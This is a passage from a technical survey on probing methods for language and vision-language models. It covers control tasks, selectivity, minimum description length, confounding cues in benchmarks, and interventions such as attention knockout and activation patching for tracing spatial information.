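In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes can memorise. They probed ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers on top of word vectors that ignore context. The real task was to label each word in an English sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and the probes were trained on 39,832 annotated sentences.

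The control task assigned one random tag to each word type, meaning each distinct word rather than each occurrence. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. The random tags had roughly the same proportions as the real ones, so guessing common tags helped about equally on both tasks.

These labels are random, so ELMo cannot have learned them, but a probe can because each word keeps the same label in every sentence. If Hewitt and Liang had drawn a new label for every occurrence, all probes would have scored at chance on the test sentences, and the control could not have measured memorisation. The best possible score on their version is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

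They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and found the following for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

On the control task, even the linear probe learned the arbitrary tag for most words. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. The probes look equally good on the real task alone, but the nonlinear probe could have reached most of its 97.3 percent accuracy there by memorising a tag for each word.

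The results were less clear-cut for a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically. The control task gave each word type one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of states and is the nearest equivalent of a linear one, was 89.0 percent accurate on the real task and 82.4 percent on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0 percent, so its selectivity was slightly negative. But it was clearly more accurate than the bilinear probe on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

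Hewitt and Liang also compared the probes' errors on parts of speech. The nonlinear probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural ones. They suspect that these probes detected "looks plural" and "is a name" separately and combined them. Nanda explains the nonlinear Othello probes similarly, except that in Othello the combination gave the right answer.

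### Restricting the probe

Researchers usually tune a probe for accuracy on held-out examples, but this does not stop the probe from memorising words, since a memorised word list also works on held-out sentences. Hewitt and Liang therefore tested which restrictions on the probe raise selectivity without reducing accuracy much.

Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and units during training, was the most popular restriction at the time. It helped linear and bilinear probes but was unreliable for nonlinear ones, and at a typical setting it lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. Cutting the probe with one hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix in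 the corresponding way raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0.

Using fewer training sentences also helped with parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words. On grammatical dependencies, it lowered accuracy too much. A penalty on large weights worked better there, raising the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 while accuracy fell from 92.3 to 90.5 percent. Stopping training early made little difference on parts of speech but helped nonlinear probes somewhat on dependencies.

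A linear probe that distinguishes "left" from "right" already depends on a single direction, so reducing the rank of its weight matrix can't limit its capacity further. The remaining ways to limit capacity are to adjust the weight penalty or the number of training scenes.

### When accuracy and selectivity disagree about layers

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better for parts of speech than its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with selectivity. They added a version of ELMo with untrained recurrent layers on top of the trained word vectors. The linear probes scored as follows, with the control accuracy worked out from the other two columns:

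| States | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the second's, but the second layer's selectivity is 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that this helps the probe guess the part of speech. Accuracy alone would also suggest that the second layer offers almost nothing beyond an untrained network, but its much higher selectivity makes that less plausible.

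However, selectivity rises from the first layer to the second only because the control score falls. The second layer may contain less information about which word it is, without representing parts of speech any better. The same ambiguity arises when selectivity is plotted over reasoning stages. If a probe's accuracy for "left" falls from 0.90 to 0.85 while its control accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60, selectivity rises from 0.10 to 0.25 even though the relation has become harder to decode. Researchers should plot the two accuracies separately, because selectivity alone doesn't show which one changed.

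### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as estimating mutual information, and they reject the distinction between reading a fact from the states and learning the task. They also find the control task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

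The case for usable information, described earlier, answers the first objection, since a probe can usefully measure how easy a fact is to read. The second objection is a good reason not to choose probes by selectivity alone, but it is weaker for spatial relations in a scene. Word meanings have to be memorised, but the side the mug is on changes from picture to picture, so a probe that memorises a side for each object has not found the relation.

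Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions instead. These leave the labels as they are and strip information from the states. A function c keeps only part of the state R, and the gain is what the rest adds:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

In their comparison of BERT with fastText, the control function c replaced BERT's state for a word with the word's fastText vector. BERT's states had no reliable advantage on parts of speech, but in all eleven languages they carried more information about the type of grammatical dependency between two words. The gain ranged from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 bits in English. In a spatial study, c could keep only the names of the two objects and the order in which the question mentions them. The gain would then measure how much information the states add to what the names and their order reveal. Belinkov cites later work by Zhu and Rudzicz, which found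 that control tasks and control functions are almost equivalent as criteria, in theory and in practice.

Another objection is that control accuracy may not depend only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this on GPT-2 by running the same control task on the trained model and on a copy with random weights. If accuracy on the task's random labels depended only on the probe, the two scores would match.

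| Probe | Model | Part of speech | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | trained | 89.6% | 48.8% |
| Linear | random weights | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Nonlinear | trained | 94.0% | 69.6% |
| Nonlinear | random weights | 47.9% | 45.7% |

The control score measures how well a given probe can memorise from a given set of states. It is useful because the real score comes from the same probe and the same states. But a control score from one layer or reasoning stage cannot serve for another, so researchers have to repeat the control at every layer and stage they probe.

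### Untrained models as a baseline

The baseline from an untrained model depends on which weights the researchers randomise. An untrained ELMo reached 96.3 percent on parts of speech, less than a point below the trained one, while an untrained GPT-2 reached 38.8 percent with a linear probe. The scores probably differ partly because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, whereas the GPT-2 study randomised all the weights.

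In a vision-language model, researchers can likewise randomise the whole model, or randomise only the language model and keep the trained image encoder, which turns the picture into tokens. If they keep the encoder, a high baseline would mean that the probe can find which side the mug is on from the image features, without the language model's training. The baseline for a fully random model could be low just because its image features are poor.

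An untrained model cannot replace a control task, because it understates how much the probe can memorise from the trained model. On GPT-2, the nonlinear probe memorised 69.6 percent of the control labels from the trained model's states but only 45.7 percent from the untrained copy's.

Testing a probe on a model with random weights and testing it on control labels can rank probes in opposite orders. Li, Cotterell and Sachan also tried a method without a separate classifier. They trained a series of vectors to place before the text and had GPT-2 produce the label itself. With random weights, this did barely better than always choosing the most common tag, so it is the most trustworthy of their three methods by that test. On the trained model, however, it learned 74.5 percent of the control labels, more than either probe, which makes it the least selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside*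 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, recommends using both checks and repeating the experiments over several random seeds and data splits.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. In its setup, Alice has a set of hidden states with their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the states make the labels easy to predict, she can send a short message. If predicting them takes a complicated probe, she has to send the probe too, which makes the message longer.

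They describe two ways to compute the length. The variational code adds the cost of the probe's weights to the cost of the labels. It charges less for weights that need little precision, and training removes units that do not earn their cost. The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything so far, and so on:

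L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | its states, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

A made-up example shows what this adds to accuracy. Suppose the 300 training scenes with the mug and the book arrive in blocks of 20, 40, 80 and 160. With two possible labels, encoding the first block's labels takes 20 bits at any stage.

| Stage | Bits per label in blocks 2, 3 and 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|
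| Early | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 20 + 20 + 24 + 32 = 96 bits |
| Late | 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 | 20 + 36 + 56 + 32 = 144 bits |

By the last block, the probes predict equally well at both stages, so a test at that point would show no difference between the stages. But the late-stage probe needs many more examples to predict that well, and its code is 50% longer.

Voita and Titov tried both codes on ELMo, with the same control task and a probe with two hidden layers. These are the results for the online code:

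| States | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control | Code length, real task | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the control task's random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take far more bits to encode. The variational code is also longer for the random tags, because they need a larger probe. With ELMo's first layer as input, training cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real task, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's size and depth, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the control task in eight of ten settings,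 but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten. The random seed changed which of ELMo's two layers gave the higher accuracy, but the first layer always gave the shorter code.

Description length and selectivity give conflicting results on that last point, since selectivity favours the second layer. The code is shorter when anything makes the real labels easy to learn, including an easily recognised word, whereas selectivity is lower when words are easy to recognise from the states. A short code therefore shows that the labels follow some simple pattern in the states, but that pattern may not be the fact the researchers are testing for. For example, if the mug is usually on the left when the question names it first, a probe can learn that from a handful of scenes.

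### Controls for reasoning steps

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for anything larger. Hewitt and Liang's design suggests that researchers can generally start with a feature that recurs in both the training and test examples and that a probe could use instead of the fact being tested. They then give each value of that feature a fixed random label.

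In a study with many kinds of objects, the control task could assign labels by the pair of object names. Every scene with a lamp and a cup might get the label "left" and every scene with a shoe and a bowl "right", whatever the pictures show. This control is useless if the only objects are a mug and a book, because every scene would get the same label. It would also be useless for the sums of Kudo and colleagues, because their test expressions never occur in training.

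A probe on a chain of thought can also predict labels from a hidden state's position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to account for this in a study of 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks. They labelled each hidden state in a chain of thought by whether copying it into a run without written reasoning made the model answer correctly. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen2.5-7B.

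Mehrafarin and Konstas split the data by question, but that leaves another cue: earlier states in a chain succeed more often than later ones. A probe could get a good score by working out roughly how far into the text a state lies and predicting the usual success rate there. They built two controls against this:

- The origin control gives all states at one position, such as the fortieth token, the same random label, and keeps the overall share of successes. A probe can learn it only by telling positions apart.
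- The within-position shuffle exchanges the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its exact success rate, but which question succeeds there becomes random.

They trained a separate set of probes on each control and subtracted its AUC from that of the real probes:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUC on the origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
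| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| AUC on the within-position shuffle | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the within-position shuffle | 0.284 | 0.263 |

A more obvious control would shuffle the labels over all states, regardless of position, but it would miss the problem. Suppose that 40 percent of states in the first half of each chain succeed and 10 percent in the second half, and that a probe can tell only which half a state is in. A random success then comes from the first half with probability 0.8, and a random failure with probability 0.4. Counting ties as one half, the probe's AUC is

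0.8 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.70

Shuffling the success labels across all states gives both halves a success rate of 25 percent. Knowing the half then no longer helps predict success, so the control probe's AUC is 0.50, compared with 0.70 for the original probe. This selectivity of 0.20 would lead to the wrong conclusion that the probe reads something about success beyond position. Shuffling within each half keeps the success rates at 40 and 10 percent, so the control probe also gets 0.70 and selectivity is correctly zero.

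Position mattered little in the study. The within-position shuffle gave AUCs of 0.552 and 0.532, only slightly above the 0.50 expected from a full shuffle. The origin control is a harsher test, so it yields lower selectivities. Its labels are the same for every state at a position, so a probe that could read position perfectly would get them all right. In the within-position shuffle, the same probe would learn only the success rate at each position.

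Selectivity against the within-position shuffle was positive for all 25 tasks in both models, so position does not explain the spatial results. On Navigate, a spatial task about following a series of moves, this selectivity was 0.344 for Llama and 0.254 for Qwen2.5-7B. On Geometric Shapes, it was 0.361 for Llama and 0.401 for Qwen, the highest of any task for each model. On questions about causes, Qwen's selectivity was only 0.042 against the shuffle and was negative against the origin control.

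Question difficulty could still explain some of the probe's selectivity. If easy questions have many successful states throughout their chains, a probe that recognises easy questions will separate successes from failures at every position. Shuffling labels within each position breaks the link between questions and labels, so the control probe cannot use difficulty, and any advantage the real probe gains from difficulty counts as selectivity. Shuffling labels among the states of each question instead would preserve that question's success rate and show how much of the score comes from recognising easy questions.

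## Labels a probe can guess from other cues

A control task detects memorisation, but a probe can also score well by using other information in the hidden states that correlates with the label. Suppose that in 80 percent of the mug-and-book scenes, the question names the object on the left first. The states probably encode which object was named first, and a probe that uses only this information will be right on about 80 percent of held-out scenes, even if the states contain no information about where the objects are.

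A restricted probe can still use naming order, which may take up only a single direction. A control task does not reveal this, because its random labels are unrelated to naming order. The probe does badly on them, so selectivity is high. New test scenes do not reveal it either, because naming order correlates with the spatial labels in the same way as in the training scenes.

A probe may rely on such a cue even when the states encode the relation perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for probes that choose the boundary with the widest margin, which logistic regression approaches if it trains long enough without a weight penalty. Suppose a state is (x, y), where x is +1 if the mug is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and y is +2 or −2 depending on naming order. If x and y always have the same sign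 in the training scenes, the widest-margin probe computes x + 2y. For a new scene with the mug on the left but the opposite naming order, the score is 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe predicts "right". It gets every scene with a reversed naming order wrong, although x alone would always give the correct answer. The proof requires the cue to agree with the label only for the training examples closest to the boundary.

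### Three benchmarks for three types of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether a language model represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. (Deduction applies rules, induction generalises from cases, and abduction looks for the best explanation.) As is common in such work, they took each type from a different benchmark, with 250 deduction problems from LogiQA 2.0, 250 induction problems from ARC-Challenge and 250 abduction problems from αNLI. The benchmark a problem came from therefore completely determined its label. The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-14B at the last token of the prompt. At layer 32 of 40, the probes identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy.

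A probe for the source benchmark necessarily scored 100 percent too, since every LogiQA problem has the label "deductive" and no other problem does. The benchmarks differ in topic, wording and layout. For instance, αNLI offers two possible answers and the others offer four. When Sahoo and colleagues left out αNLI, the probe still separated the other two almost perfectly, so it could use differences other than the number of options.

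They then tried to remove the effect of format. They fitted a regression that predicts each hidden state from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. New probes trained on what remained were about 33.5 percent accurate, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. They concluded that format accounts for the entire separation.

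The perfect score is not evidence that the model represents types of reasoning, because recognising the benchmark would be enough to produce it. But the fall to chance is not evidence against such a representation, because it would have happened whether or not the model had one.

### Why the score had to fall

A regression on the source benchmark predicts the benchmark's average hidden state for each problem, so subtracting the prediction leaves every benchmark with an average of zero. Adding response length to the regression does not change this, and the number of options adds no information because it depends only on the benchmark. Because benchmark and reasoning type coincide, every reasoning type also has an average of zero. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients a little and so may leave a trace of the differences between benchmarks. Any trace must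 have been small, because the probe for the source also fell to about 33.5 percent.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that when all classes have the same average state, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. The proof is short. Let L(s, t) be the loss when the probe gives scores s and the correct label is t. The usual log loss is convex in the scores, so its average over a group of examples is at least the loss at the group's average score (Jensen's inequality). The scores are linear in the state, so the average score for label t is Wmₜ + b, where mₜ is the average state for that label. This gives

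average loss ≥ Σ p(t) L(Wmₜ + b, t)

If every mₜ equals the same vector m, the right-hand side becomes

Σ p(t) L(Wm + b, t)

which is the loss of a probe that ignores the state and always outputs the scores Wm + b. Every linear probe therefore does at least as badly as some constant guess. In the terms used earlier, the usable information for linear probes is zero.

The product of two numbers from the earlier example is a case of this, because both labels have the same average state. The theorem concerns loss, not accuracy, and the best linear boundary still got three of the four cases right. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, a brain-imaging study, also notes that a linear classifier can separate two conditions with identical averages if their noise differs. However, ordinary training minimises loss, so it does not favour such a boundary.

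If Qwen3-14B had a direction that encoded deduction as +1, induction as 0 and abduction as −1, independently of format, the source benchmark would predict that value exactly and the regression would remove it. The probes would then fall to chance, just as they would if the model had no such direction. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that regressing out the source may remove genuine signal, and they suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length, but their main conclusion does not reflect this limitation.

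They offer other evidence that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. When they matched its written solutions to descriptions of the three types, 42.5 percent matched the intended type, compared with 33.3 percent expected by chance. With several hundred solutions, this excess is small but clear, but like the probe score, it may reflect differences in topic. They also tried to shift the model from one type to another by changing its hidden states. This had no significant effect, but they tested it on at most 15 problems.

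### Making the cue and the label disagree

To tell a cue from a label, researchers need examples in which the two disagree. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, constructed such examples for another disputed use of probes, detecting whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Earlier probes had learned from benchmark questions and user chats, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova had a language model rewrite chats as benchmark questions, and took casual prompts from a test of dialogue understanding, which gave all four combinations. The table shows what share of each group the probes classified as tests, using hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

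| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | Chats | Chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chats only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the layout. The second identifies the purpose correctly in every layout, but it was trained and tested on the same four sources. Both groups of ordinary prompts also come from one collection of chats, so the probe may have learned to recognise that collection. A stricter test would use a source that was not in the training data.

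*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) constructs a direction that carries information only about the surface form of the prompts, not about evaluation, and finds that this direction recovers much of each published score. This kind of baseline takes little effort, and researchers can run it on data they did not design.

The mug-and-book study can follow Devbunova's design by using 100 scenes for each combination of side and naming order, so that naming order doesn't predict the side. If the scenes already exist, researchers can discard some until the combinations are balanced, or regress out naming order. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) compares these two approaches for brain scans, where the same problem arises.

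Regression does more harm the more closely the cue follows the label. If naming order agrees with the side in 80 percent of scenes and both are evenly split, their correlation is 0.6. Regressing out naming order then leaves 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of the variance of a feature that encodes the side perfectly. At 100 percent agreement it leaves none, as happened with the three benchmarks.

### Probes within one navigation task

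Changing what the probe has to distinguish can also remove a cue. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether training on images changes how models reason about space in plain text. They first trained probes to distinguish 250 navigation problems from 250 problems about true and false expressions. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text, the probe scored 100 percent at all 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues recognised that this revealed nothing about space, because the probe could tell the two sets apart by words like "left" and "forward" in one and "True" and "and" in the other.

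They therefore trained new probes on the navigation problems alone. Each problem lists a series of moves and asks whether they lead back to the start. A simulator followed the moves and computed where they end, and its answers to the original question matched the official ones on all 250 problems. The probes then had to predict two things from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt:

- whether the endpoint lies ahead of or behind the start, for the 126 problems where it is one or the other;
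- whether the total displacement is larger than the median, for all 250.

All the examples now come from one task with one format, so recognising the task no longer helps a probe guess the label. Across ten models, accuracy on the first question ranged from 0.825 to 0.904, against 0.67 for always giving the more common answer. With 126 problems, the standard error is about three percentage points, so even the lowest score is well above the baseline. The average of the accuracies for "ahead" and "behind" ranged from 0.795 to 0.885, against 0.50 for a constant guess. On displacement, scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.83, against a baseline of 0.50.

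This is much better evidence of spatial information than the first probe gave, but the probes could still be relying on word cues within the task. In eight of the ten models, the endpoint probe did best at the embedding layer, before the model had done much processing. The last token's embedding contains nothing about earlier words, so these states have presumably passed through at least one round of attention. A single round could collect a rough mix of the words in the instructions, and a route described with more "backward" than "forward" will often end behind the start. A probe trained on word counts alone would show how much of the score these cues could explain. The displacement probe did best in late layers, which fits better with a model that works out the position, although long lists of moves and large numbers may also go with large displacements. For most models, the reported score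 is also the best of several dozen layers, so it is somewhat inflated.

### Cues in spatial reasoning steps

The most direct cue is a statement of the relation in the text. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* trains its probes on sentences such as "The mug is to the left of the book" and tests them on pairs of objects that do not occur in training. The probe therefore cannot succeed by memorising pairs, but it can still succeed by detecting the word "left". One remedy is to use "The book is to the right of the mug" equally often, so that each label occurs with both words. Another is to probe a relation that the text implies but never states, such as which side of a lamp the mug is on when the text relates each of them only to the book. In a chain of thought, researchers can mask the relation, as in the maze study, or probe before the model writes it, as Kudo and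 colleagues did with sums.

A probe can use a step's position in the chain to guess the label only when the same probe covers several steps. Mehrafarin and Konstas had to control for this cue. Training a separate probe for each step removes it. If there are too few examples for that, a baseline given only the step number shows how much position contributes.

A probe can also guess the label from the length of the reasoning chain, since longer routes usually need longer descriptions. To address this, researchers can match lengths across labels. In Devbunova's data, the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median chat had 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and drew the same number of chats from each band. Researchers running a maze study could do the same with the number of reasoning steps for "near" and "far" goals. They should match the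 length up to the probed point as well as the total, because the model's state there depends only on the text so far.

Height in a picture is a strong cue to distance, because objects farther away on the ground appear higher up. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this holds in EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of questions about photographs. The farther object was higher in 80.9 percent of the depth questions and lower in 10.7 percent, and the heights were similar in the rest. A probe that chose the higher object, and guessed when the heights were similar, would score about 85 percent without any information about depth. Models also seem to use this cue. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned on two million spatial examples answered 60.9 percent of the questions correctly when the farther object was higher and 24.0 percent when it was lower.

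At a minimum, researchers should report probe scores separately for these two groups. Min and colleagues also built a set of images without this cue, called SpatialTunnel. Two objects sit at fixed depths in a corridor, and each can be at any of 16 points around the floor, walls and ceiling, so the farther object can appear low as easily as high. They randomize the objects' sizes too, because otherwise a probe could pick the smaller-looking object as the farther one.

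A probe for left and right can guess the label from where a single object sits in the frame. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, probed ten image encoders, each of which condenses a picture into one vector. On photographs from the What's Up benchmark, linear probes for left and right scored between 0.65 and 0.94. Only one object moves between paired photographs, so its position can reveal the label without any comparison with the other object. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two objects onto a plain background and swapped them, so that both pictures had the same two positions filled, the probes fell to near chance for nine of the ten encoders. The probes still distinguished objects placed side by side from objects placed one above the other almost perfectly.

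Mostajabdaveh and Zhou attribute the drop to the step that condenses the image, because the encoders' features for individual patches still contained the relation. The pasted images also differ from photographs in other ways, but the drop is what one would expect if the probes had succeeded on the photographs by locating just one object. Swapping the objects is an easy test to add to any study with generated scenes.

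The data has to be split by scene because scenes shared between the training and test sets usually raise the probe's score. Shared scenes can also lower the score. If the two pictures of a matched pair have opposite labels, and one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that recognises the scene will tend to give the wrong answer, and its score may drop below chance. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou avoid this by keeping all photographs of the same two objects in one group when they divide the data. In a study of reasoning steps, the group should also include every hidden state from every chain of thought about that scene, along with mirrored copies and reworded questions.

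## Why a late probe score can stay high

If researchers have balanced their labels, split their data by scene and ruled out other cues the probe could use, a high score late in the reasoning shows that the spatial relation is readable at that point. It doesn't show how the information got there, because attention can bring it in from anywhere earlier in the context.

### Four routes to one score

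Suppose a vision-language model has to answer which side the mug is on, and writes: "Measured from the left edge, the mug is at 80 and the book is at 210. So the mug is on the left. The answer is". A linear probe reads "left" from the hidden state at the final "is". The relation could have reached that state in four ways:

- Keeping: the model worked out the relation while processing the question and stored it in the hidden states over the question's tokens. The last token takes it from there.
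- Rereading: the last token attends to the image tokens and gets the relation from them.
- Copying: the last token attends to the word "left" in the reasoning.
- Fresh computation: the last token collects the numbers 80 and 210 from the text, and the layers above compare them.

The routes can also combine, for example if the model rereads where each object is and then compares the two positions.

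The probe's score depends only on where the state lies along the probe's direction. Let s be +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", and let k, r, c and f be the amounts that keeping, rereading, copying and fresh computation add to the state. Its position along the direction is then

z = s(k + r + c + f) + noise

If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the probe is right with probability Φ(k + r + c + f), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. Any four amounts that add up to 1.75 therefore give an accuracy of 0.96. At the end of the question, the model has no reasoning to copy from yet, so the relation has to come from the image. After that, a model that only keeps the relation and a model that only copies it from its reasoning can produce the same flat curve at 0.96.

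To tell the routes apart, researchers have to change something in the run, hold the rest of the text fixed, and recompute every hidden state after the change. They then use the same probe they trained on ordinary runs.

| Route | Change to the run | Result that points to this route |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping | Replace the hidden states over the question with those from a mirrored scene | The probe switches to "right" |
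| Rereading | Block attention from the reasoning to the image tokens | The probe's accuracy falls |
| Copying | Write "right" in place of "left" in the reasoning | The probe switches to "right" |
| Fresh computation | Exchange 80 and 210 and leave "left" as it is | The probe switches to "right" |

A switch is stronger evidence than a fall, because blocking attention may disturb the hidden states in ways unrelated to the mug. Most published tests of this kind score the model's answers instead of a probe, so they show how a fact reaches the answer but give only indirect evidence about how it reached the state that a probe reads.

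### Relations kept over the question

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) ran the test for keeping on Qwen3-VL-4B. The model had to say in one word where one object was relative to another. They paired each picture with a second one that had a different correct answer, using the mirror image for photographs. They then ran the model on the first picture but replaced the hidden states over the question's words with those from the second. The model's answer matched the second picture in 98 percent of cases with generated shapes and 91 percent with photographs, even though the image tokens still showed the first.

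Replacing states one layer at a time showed where the spatial relation moves from the image tokens to the question tokens. In early layers, the answer depended on the image tokens' states. From the middle layers on, replacing those states no longer changed the answer, because the relation had already moved.

The route from image to answer depends on the task and the pictures. When the model named an object, the answer came directly from the image tokens. When it located an object in the frame, the answer came from the image tokens for generated shapes, but for photographs it followed the question's states in 90 percent of cases. A result from clean generated scenes may therefore not hold for photographs, even with the same model and a nearly identical question.

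The image tokens may still encode a fact after the model has stopped reading it from them. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, trained linear probes on the average state of the image tokens in four models. The probes could still read some visual facts in late layers where replacing those states no longer had a consistent effect on the answer. A plot of probe scores by layer doesn't distinguish these facts from ones the model is still reading from the image tokens.

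### Blocking a second look at the image

Salazar and colleagues studied answers of a single word, where the model has little chance to look again. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reread the image during longer answers. Their method, attention knockout, prevents chosen positions from attending to the image tokens. Normally, position i gives each earlier position j a score a, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Knockout adds a mask m to the scores:

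weight of j for i = exp(aᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aᵢₖ + mᵢₖ)

The mask is −∞ for blocked pairs and 0 for all others. Since e to the power of −∞ is zero, a blocked image token gets no weight, and the weights on the other tokens increase so that they still sum to 1. Hidden states computed before the block are unchanged, so they keep any image information they contain.

The knockout loss is the resulting drop in accuracy, in percentage points:

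Δ = accuracy without knockout − accuracy with knockout

The two runs use the same pictures and questions, and the model has the same early access to the image in both. They differ only in whether its later access is blocked. Researchers can find out how long the model continues to rely on the image by starting the block after a set number of answer tokens.

Osaka and colleagues mainly tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In one task, the model had to count the shapes of a given colour in a picture with six or seven shapes. When it answered directly, blocking the image from the answer's tokens caused no observed loss of accuracy. Blocking the image from the question's tokens reduced accuracy if the block began below about layer 44 of 64. As with Salazar and colleagues' spatial relations, the question's hidden states already contained the information needed to answer.

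When the model reasoned in writing first, blocking the image from the start of the response lowered its score by 24 to 28 points on a set of 50 pictures. The loss was about two thirds as large if the block began after 32 tokens instead of one, and it was small after 64. The loss disappeared when the model was given the same instruction to reason but forced to answer immediately, so the instruction itself was not the cause. On photographs from TallyQA, a counting benchmark, the contrast between direct and reasoned answers was the same, but the loss had already faded when the block began after 32 tokens. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) also finds that long reasoning does not always need continuous access to all the image tokens.

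A model can answer a question from information it has retained from the image, yet reread the image when it reasons about the same question at length. If a probe can decode a spatial relation at the end of the question and again thirty tokens into the reasoning, the model may have read that relation from the image both times rather than retained it.

### What the text already states

The loss could fade with time alone, or because the text comes to contain what the model needs. Osaka and colleagues tested this by adding text to the counting questions. A list of every object's colour, shape and location, without the count, removed the loss wherever the block began. With either the same list minus the colours or unrelated text of the same length, blocking the image during the first 64 tokens still caused a loss at least about as large as with no added text.

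They also tested what happens when the model writes the colours itself. In a two-part task, the model first says which quarter of the picture contains, say, the only red triangle, and then how many blue objects are in that quarter. The correct first answer, "lower right", contains none of the colours needed to answer the second question. Blocking the image just before the model first named another object's colour lowered the model's score by 16.7 points. Once the text contained enough to determine the count, blocking the image did not lower the score.

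To check that blocking did not simply disrupt the model, Osaka and colleagues replaced the image tokens' stored states with those from a recoloured picture that had a different count. This moved answers toward the new count when done before the colours appeared in the text, but had no observed effect when done afterwards. However, the later replacement also came further into the response, when the model may already have computed its answer, so the colours in the text may not be why it could do without the image.

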